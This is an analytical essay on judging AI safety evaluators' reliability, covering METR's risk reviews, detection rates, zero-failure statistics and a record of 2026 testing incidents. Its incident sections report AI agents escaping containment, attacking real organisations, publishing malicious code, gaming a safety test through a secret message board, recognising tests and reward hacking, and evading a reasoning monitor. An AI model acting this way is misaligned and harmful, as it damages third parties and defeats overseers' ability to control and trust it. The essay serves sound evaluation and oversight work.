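# Judging the reliability of AI safety evaluators when serious failures are rare

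## What does it mean for an AI safety evaluator to be reliable?

AI safety evaluators are organisations that test AI systems, or check developers' claims about them, and tell others how dangerous those systems are. They include government bodies, non-profits, firms, and teams inside the companies that build the systems. Lawmakers have begun to rely on them. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of evaluators. Anyone who uses such a registry needs a way to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and waiting to see whose assurances turn out wrong works poorly when serious failures are rare.

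METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. In this review, published on 28 October 2025, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) agreed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 carried a low risk of catastrophic sabotage. Catastrophic sabotage means harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe. More than a year has passed, and nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to either model.

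METR may have judged the models well, but they may also simply have been harmless. In that case, anyone who said "low risk" would have been right, even without examining them. Evaluators sensibly treat a lack of major incidents as evidence about a model. In March 2026, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident in its verdict on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, without weeks of public use free of major incidents. Whether a lack of incidents should also make readers trust the evaluator more depends on what the evaluator promised and how often it would have been right by default.

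### Who the evaluators are and what they issue

METR and Apollo Research are outside groups. Apollo concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute, known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government. Irregular is a private firm that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. The developers also have their own teams. For example, Anthropic published an internal review by two of its employees alongside METR's external review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

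These bodies issue different kinds of evaluation. Many measure capability, or what a model can do. For example, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, the most difficult the institute had built, in every completed run. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result does not describe the products that the public uses.

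Other work tests safeguards, the filters and monitors that developers put around a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the institute's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that produced prohibited cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

METR's 2025 review examined, claim by claim, Anthropic's argument that sabotage risk was very low. METR asked for unpublished evidence, questioned staff, and graded each claim on how rigorous the reasoning was, whether the information was adequate, and how far METR agreed. Writing about outside risk assessment on the forum LessWrong, Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, calls this evidence analysis and distinguishes it from fact generation, such as running a dangerous-capability test. He suspects that the two need very different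 skills and doubts that one organisation should always do both. If he is right, a good record at measuring capabilities is weak evidence that the same organisation reviews risk arguments well.

The distinction matters because later events can contradict only some of this work. If a model breaks into a test network and never attacks a real one, the measurement was still correct. A low score is often only a lower bound on what a model can do, though it looks more like a promise of safety. OpenAI notes that in one of the UK institute's cyber tests, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range. Evaluators know this and word their results cautiously. The British trade body techUK (2024) reported that the institute did not intend its evaluations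 to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe", and Apollo Research holds that evaluations alone cannot assure safety. This caution is justified, but it means that when a tested system later does harm, the evaluator may have given no verdict that the harm could prove wrong.

An assurance is a claim that a specified risk from a specified system is absent or acceptably low. METR's conclusion of October 2025 is a narrow assurance. Anthropic's report did not cover help to novices in making biological weapons, so an attack of that kind with Opus 4's help would not refute METR's conclusion. The conclusion also doesn't quantify "low". A single catastrophe of the kind it covers would count heavily against it without refuting it, since low risks sometimes come true.

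In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers, which gives outsiders definite verdicts to score.

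### Two rates, and three things that are not reliability

An evaluator's verdict can meet the truth in four ways.

| | The system is dangerous | The system is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator warns** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **The evaluator clears it** | False assurance | Correct assurance |

An evaluator's reliability consists of two rates, one for each column. The detection rate is the share of truly dangerous systems that the evaluator finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless systems that it wrongly warns about. Neither is enough alone, since an evaluator that called every system dangerous would have a perfect detection rate and be useless. Both rates can also vary with the type of danger. A team that finds nearly every hacking capability may be poor at finding deception, and OpenAI's playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment,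 a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers did not intend.

Much of the public argument about evaluators concerns their independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes White House officials and AI executives who think the existing groups are too close to the leading companies, and critics who object to some METR staff's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. Independence affects whether an evaluator would report a danger it had found, but it doesn't guarantee that the evaluator would find the danger. An independent group with weak tests can miss a danger and truthfully report that it found nothing.

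Access to evidence is also distinct from reliability. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors access to a large body of private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked from the company's own report alone in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Deeper access should help a competent evaluator find more, but readers who cannot see the evidence must still take the evaluator's competence on trust.

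Even honest evaluators can misread a test. According to OpenAI, METR's first measurement of GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. An equally honest team that skipped this review would have published an estimate about twice as high.

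Evaluations can also err in the other direction, by making a model look safer than it is. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning traces showed notable signs that it recognised an alignment test. A model that recognises a test might behave well for that reason, and the evaluator's sincerity would not prevent the error.

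Brundage and colleagues set out separate principles for independence, access and rigour. They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade an audit partly by how much the auditor must take from the company on trust. A reader could use the levels to judge how thorough an audit was, but would need other evidence to estimate what share of real dangers audits of that kind catch.

### A worked example

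Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous in some specific way. The base rate, which is how common the danger is before anyone tests for it, is then 2%. This figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one. Three evaluators each judge all 1,000 systems, and none raises a false alarm. Evaluator A finds 90% of the dangerous systems, and Evaluator B finds 50%. Evaluator C clears every system without testing any.

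| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems found | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Dangerous systems cleared | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless systems cleared | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| All systems cleared | 982 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Share of clearances that are false | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Chance that 20 clearances contain no false one | 96% | 82% | 67% |

B lets through five times as many dangerous systems as A, yet 99% of B's clearances are correct, compared with 99.8% of A's. Even C, which did nothing, is right 98% of the time. These figures are high mostly because dangerous systems are rare, so the share of an evaluator's assurances that were right is a poor measure of its reliability.

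If A also wrongly flagged 5% of the 980 harmless systems, it would issue 49 false warnings alongside its 18 correct ones, so only about one warning in four would be correct. The share of its clearances that were false would stay at about 0.2%. The accuracy of an evaluator's clearances is therefore almost no guide to its false-alarm rate, which has to be judged by checking its warnings.

The bottom row of the table adds exposure, the number of assurances, runs or months in which a failure could have occurred and been seen. Each of B's clearances has a 99% chance of being correct, so the chance that 20 in a row are correct is 0.99^20, or about 82%. This assumes that the 20 systems are unrelated to one another and that every dangerous system B clears later fails in public. If some of those failures stay hidden, B's chance of a spotless record is higher than 82%.

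A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Twenty clearances without a failure have a 96% chance under A's detection rate and an 82% chance under B's, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. A regulator who began with even odds that a given evaluator was an A or a B should move to only about 54% for A after 20 clean results.

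METR's review of Opus 4 is weaker evidence of reliability because it provides close to a single assurance to test. METR thought its conclusion also held for similar models, but those are hardly separate trials. On the invented figures, one clean result is 1.008 times as probable from A as from B. Waiting longer does not help much. Each month without an incident makes it more likely that a hidden danger would have appeared by now, but watching one system for twelve months still tests only one assurance.

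The number of opportunities for failure matters just as much when failures have occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the UK institute's 43 test runs. Nine such runs in 43 million would call for a quite different response.

Those runs count as serious incidents, a term used from here on for events in which an AI system causes, or directly contributes to, significant real harm or unauthorised action. A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but for a safeguard, a person or luck. In practice, people use the term more loosely. In a security update of August 2026, METR (2026) applied "near-misses" to two attacks by outsiders on its own computer systems. In one, the attackers stole an access key and used up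 a substantial amount of credit, but METR judged the consequences limited. Whoever counts incidents has to judge where "limited" ends and "significant" begins.

### Rare, late and hard to attribute

Three obstacles make it hard for outsiders to infer an evaluator's true detection rate from the record they see. The arithmetic includes only one of them, the rarity of serious failures. B issues about 99 clearances for every false one, and A issues 491.

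Because some failures are discovered late, even fewer are on record at any given time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes a break-in by a Claude model in January 2026 that the company identified only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. A count of failures made that spring would have left it out.

A missed failure counts against an evaluator only if the evaluator had a chance to detect it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the trouble in the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 case involving OpenAI, arose early in development, so tests of the final model could not have caught it. Counting the incident as a miss by an evaluator that saw only the finished model would measure when the developer gave it access rather than how reliable it is.

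## What does the public record of AI evaluators show so far?

The public record is short. METR gave six public assurances between October 2025 and November 2026, five about Anthropic's models alone and one about the AI agents that four companies were running internally. METR accounts for most of the record partly because bodies such as the UK institute avoid calling any system safe. The known failures came to light in the summer of 2026, and all of them happened during model testing.

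### METR's assurances

| Published | Risk and models | Developer's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, not fully negligible | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026 | Catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research | Very low | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
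| May 2026 | "Rogue deployments" by internal agents at four companies | None | Small ones plausible, highly robust ones beyond the agents' means |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's models as of July 2026 | Low | Agreed, as a best guess |
| November 2026 | Catastrophe from the same models automating research | Low | Agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

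In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues based Anthropic's case on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions. METR fully agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It also accepted that each of nine routes to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models, added little risk.

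METR's main worry was that Opus 4 might make harmful choices "instinctually", without writing out the reasoning that evaluators read for warning signs. It considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and lowered its confidence only slightly. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems that METR raised. Scoring an evaluator only on its final verdicts would miss this kind of work.

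The March 2026 review of Opus 4.6 was more critical. METR (2026) drew on an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report, its own measurement of how long a task the model could complete, and early results from unreleased tests. METR disagreed most about the alignment assessment, the tests Anthropic uses to look for misaligned behaviour. It suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had made the results less reliable. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred that more might remain hidden. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

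In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. The worry is that models able to do research without people could shift power abruptly or escape human control. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* limits the verdict to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic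 models.

The October 2026 review covered misalignment in the models that Anthropic had by mid-July. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, covered the review in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). His heading was roughly that METR questions the method but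 affirms that risk is low. The reviewers in March and May had reached the same two conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November and drew on much deeper access. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger. Evidence could settle whether they had, but outsiders are poorly placed to do so because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's wider assessment.

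METR's verdict barely changed over the year, but its opinion of Anthropic's evidence got worse. In October 2025 it judged the evidence, taken together, rigorous enough to support the conclusion. By the following May it called the evidence on a different risk inadequate. METR supplemented Anthropic's evidence with its own tests and, in March and May, with the fact that nothing bad had visibly happened. This is reasonable when judging a model, but it makes the verdict harder to use when judging METR, because a reader who checks the March verdict against the same weeks without visible incidents is counting those weeks twice.

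### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's other assessment of May 2026, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. This assessment did not start from a developer's argument. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models.

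METR's report organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that between 16 February and 16 March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' attempts to find it and shut it down. METR predicted that plausible robustness would increase substantially within months, so the report's reassurance applies only to the period it studied.

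METR openly described the terms of the companies' participation. The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. Any of them could also have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it, though all four named participants stayed in. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. The possibility of silent withdrawal matters most for judging METR, because a published record can then omit the companies with the most to hide.

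### Anthropic's change of rating

Developers also assess their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but did not believe that this tendency significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions.

Four months later Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The old rating may still have been right when it was given, because the August report covered newer and more capable models and the risk itself may have risen. Anthropic also allowed that the evidence could still support "very low". But the change came partly from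 reassessing behaviour the company already knew about. Anthropic later wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of that behaviour could be.

A less noticed revision in the same report is closer to a correction. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused blog commentary, notes that Anthropic also worsened an earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, that it had missed when it made the original rating. The error was Anthropic's alone, because none of METR's six assurances covered those weapons.

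### The failures

An incident during testing can reflect badly on an evaluator because it contradicts an assurance the evaluator gave, exposes a danger that earlier tests did not look for, or shows that the evaluator let a test affect the real world. Only the first directly shows that an assurance was false.

| Incident | Disclosed in 2026 | Contradicts one of METR's assurances | Gap in earlier testing | Unsafe test |
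|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | 21 July | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Claude models in Irregular's tests (four incidents) | 30 July and September | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | 4 August | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Claude and OpenAI models in the UK institute's test | 4 August | No | Yes | Yes |

#### Hugging Face

Several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure as the reason Anthropic began searching its own files. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* describes thousands of agents coordinating through a secret message board to do well on an internal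 safety test. After finding the answers, they kept coordinating and focused on the system that would score them.

OpenAI was running this test itself, and its containment failed. An unknown flaw is more excusable than a careless setting, but OpenAI has said that its teams saw agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. The July intrusion does not contradict METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI only up to mid-March and predicted that agents would become harder to contain. That forecast should have made the intrusion less surprising, although it is debatable whether agents inside a test that OpenAI had started count as a rogue deployment.

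Three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining this incident, and METR published a report on 26 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning to review, and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to review the material, including one that had taken part in the intrusion. The researchers don't believe this agent misled them, but Cotra told Axios that they had no way to confirm this.

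#### Irregular's test environments

On 23 July, Anthropic began searching 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, and in August it found a fourth, the January break-in. All four happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left them connected to the real internet.

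The incidents involved seven runs and four models:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then used what it collected to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.
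- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered third-party systems in January 2026, after it failed to find a way to abort its task.

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations. Neither had noticed anything.

OpenAI had a similar problem at the same firm. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on 29 July of an exercise in which a fictional target's name matched a real web address. The model broke into the real site, taking it for part of the simulation. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's own data, though its audit was still running. It also told OpenAI of related incidents at other developers in the same testing environment. The incidents at Irregular therefore look more like one containment weakness affecting several customers than a series of independent mistakes. OpenAI did not publish the number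 of runs involved, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

Anthropic accepted its share of the blame for the unsafe tests. It wrote that checking every internet connection beforehand, or monitoring the runs live, could have exposed the problem sooner. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

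Those faults bear on how well Anthropic evaluates its own models. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had not missed the faults entirely, since the company had described milder forms of both in earlier publications. But it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

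METR warned in March that Anthropic's alignment assessment might be missing misbehaviour, and the company's later admission supports that warning, at least for newer models. But METR also took comfort from weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. Nobody had noticed at that point that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test in January. The model's history was therefore less clean than METR had reason to believe, though the incident doesn't refute METR's remark about public use or its verdict, which concerned catastrophic outcomes.

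The apparent rate of such failures depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's initial search found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After the fourth incident, the company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Both fractions reflect what Anthropic searched more than how the models behave, because most of those transcripts never put a model in a comparable position.

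Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation that Mythos 5 had faced. In this simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the copy was in fact a simulation and the models acted only after calling it one. Even so, the gap between one in 23,500 and 80% suggests that the failures were rare mainly because the circumstances that led to them were rare.

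Some of the automated tools meant to catch this behaviour also did poorly. Anthropic ran the transcripts of the first three incidents through its monitors. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a newer set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, caught two of the incidents and missed the most serious one. They missed it because Mythos 5 insisted that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also treated the incident as simulated.

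#### The UK institute's test

The UK institute, AISI, detected an incident in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. AISI then reviewed the transcripts and counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

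Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

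The total of nineteen actions is misleading because most of them belonged to one agent's sustained line of activity. The runs also affected one another, because agents left accounts and materials in public places and later agents picked them up. By OpenAI's account, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions began with an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. The ten runs out of 122 are therefore not independent failures, and the rate might have been quite different if AISI had isolated the runs from each other.

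Unlike Irregular, AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. But it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reassess it as models improved. It also failed to set up monitoring designed to watch the test live, or to tell the agents what they could and could not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to finish within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Such a mistake can also spoil the measurement, because an agent's failure at a wrongly described task is weak evidence about its ability.

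This was an unsafe test, and AISI treats it as a serious incident. But the institute broke no promise, because it had given no assurance about either model. It also found and published behaviour that Anthropic had not expected from its audits of Mythos 5, so counting the episode only against AISI would penalise it for investigating. Still, AISI should get only modest credit, because the exercise was meant to measure hacking ability, and a general security alarm, rather than the test itself, revealed the behaviour. AISI says the severity surprised it.

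#### The missing independent accounts

Nearly everything the public knows about the incidents at Irregular and AISI comes from the organisations involved. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. Anthropic announced the agreement in September. It runs for eight weeks and allows extensions, so the investigation should have ended by now unless it was extended. AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR on a review of its own incident, and that they were still settling the scope. As of early December 2026, neither investigation appears to have produced a public report. The Hugging Face case remains the only one of these with a published outside account.

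### What could prove the assurances wrong

METR's five verdicts on Anthropic are about the risk of catastrophe, and none of the 2026 incidents was a catastrophe. Even a catastrophe would not strictly refute the verdicts, because none of them puts a number on the risk. Much of this vagueness comes from the claims METR reviews. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, complains that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

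The wording of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports her. Its case on misalignment consists of eight main claims, seven of which are that something is low, unlikely, or likely to some degree. One of these, "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", is compatible with any number of incidents like those of the summer, provided that each does limited damage. The remaining claim is that Anthropic's list of possible routes to disaster is sufficient. A disaster by an unlisted route would be fairly direct evidence against that claim.

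The supporting claims are often much easier to test than the conclusions. Anyone with access to Opus 4 could check whether it was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. METR suspected that someone willing to spend heavily might get it to complete hour-long software tasks, for instance by having the model vote over a thousand attempts. Such a result would have corrected part of Anthropic's argument without anyone being harmed, though METR did not think it would change the conclusion.

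The Frontier Risk Report contains the only headline assurance that a single discovery could disprove. METR stated that in February and March 2026, internal agents at four companies lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust. METR would have been wrong if one of those companies found that such a deployment had been running since then, but none has reported one.

By that strict standard, one of METR's six public assurances is specific enough to be proved wrong. On a looser standard, where a catastrophe of the named kind would count as disproof, all six are. None has been proved wrong by either standard.

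## How much can a record with few or no failures prove?

None of METR's six public assurances has failed so far, but almost any evaluator could have matched that. Using the worked example's figures, even Evaluator C, which tests nothing, would have an 89% chance of issuing six clearances without a false one. Surgeons and software engineers have interpreted records like this for decades, and the mathematical methods they use show fairly exactly what a clean record rules out. A clean record needs hundreds of cases to rule out much.

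### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a fraction p of an evaluator's assurances are false, that the cases are independent of one another, and that every false assurance eventually comes to light. The chance that n assurances in a row are all correct is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians discard any value of p that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives the largest value that survives:

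p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n when n is large. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the rule for samples of more than 30 and urged doctors to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

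| Clean assurances in a row | 95% upper limit on the false-assurance rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Twenty clean assurances are therefore compatible with a false-assurance rate of one in seven. C, which does no testing, has a rate of only 2%, so 20 clean results can't distinguish an evaluator from C at this standard. Ruling out C's rate takes 149 clean results in a row, and ruling out B's rate of 1% takes 299. Evaluator A is very good but has only a 54% chance of giving 299 assurances without a false one, so a regulator who required such a record would reject it almost half the time.

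After 20 clean results, the true failure rate could be 14%, the upper limit, or it could be zero. The limit alone doesn't show which is more likely, so it is not an estimate of that rate.

In the UK institute's incident of July 2026, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. The formula gives an upper limit of 6.6% for the five together, well below the 21% of runs in which Claude Mythos 5 took such actions. But if the institute divided those runs about evenly, each model had roughly nine, and nine clean runs leave an upper limit of 28%. In that case, nobody could rule out at the 95% standard that any particular one of the five was as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5. The formula also assumes independent runs, which these were not.

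### What the reader believed beforehand

A Bayesian calculation includes what the reader knew before seeing the record, which the upper limit leaves out. The reader starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. The simplest is a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n cases without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is then 1/(n + 2). Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the rule behind this formula in the 18th century, and it is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the record. After six correct assurances, the chance that the next is false is 12.5%, and after twenty it is 4.5%.

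A uniform prior is a rather odd starting point, though it sounds neutral, because it implies a 50% chance that an evaluator's first assurance is false, when even C would be wrong only 2% of the time. After 20 clean results, a reader who starts with this prior still expects failure at more than twice C's rate. Someone who knows that dangerous systems are rare should start from a lower figure. The table compares four readers who see the same clean record. The second uses the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who want to assume little, and the last two start from C's rate of 2%.

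| Prior | No record yet | After 20 clean | After 300 clean | After 3,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 4.5% | 0.33% | 0.03% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 2.4% | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| 2%, with the weight of 50 past cases | 2% | 1.4% | 0.29% | 0.03% |
| 2%, with the weight of 500 past cases | 2% | 1.9% | 1.25% | 0.29% |

*Chance that the next assurance is false*

After 20 clean results, the readers' estimates range from 1.4% to 4.5%, only because their priors differ. By 3,000 cases the first three readers nearly agree, but the fourth, who began with a firm opinion, is still about ten times more pessimistic. No AI evaluator has a public record anywhere near that long, so for now estimates depend mostly on the prior.

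*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using a prior that contains real information. Different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice, as the first two rows show, and deliberately cautious figures can mislead someone who uses them in a later decision. The paper advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". A regulator could easily make this mistake by entering the 14% upper limit into a risk calculation as the evaluator's actual rate. She would then be treating 20 correct assurances as seven times worse than no testing at all.

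An informative prior for an AI evaluator is hard to choose, even if it is stated openly, because nobody knows the base rate of dangerous AI systems. A prior about a hospital can draw on data from thousands of other hospitals, but one about an AI evaluator is mostly a matter of judgement. People who already trust the evaluator will therefore choose a different prior from people who distrust it.

### Failures too rare to test for

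A false-assurance rate of 1% might be tolerable for minor harms, but catastrophes require a much lower rate. Aviation engineers faced a similar need for very low failure rates when software began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, and two pairs of researchers worked out what it would take to show that a program met this requirement.

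In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a program that had run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge. The chance that the program runs for another t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. To give it even odds of running for another billion hours, testers would first need to see it run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered testers who wanted even odds of a million failure-free hours but would test for only a thousand. Those testers would essentially have to believe the program was that reliable before they started testing.

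Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, they calculated that testers running one copy should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a single failure. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but they thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

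Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. In one command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from about 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. An evaluator that learns from its misses probably follows a similar pattern, improving quickly on common kinds of danger but hardly at all on rare ones.

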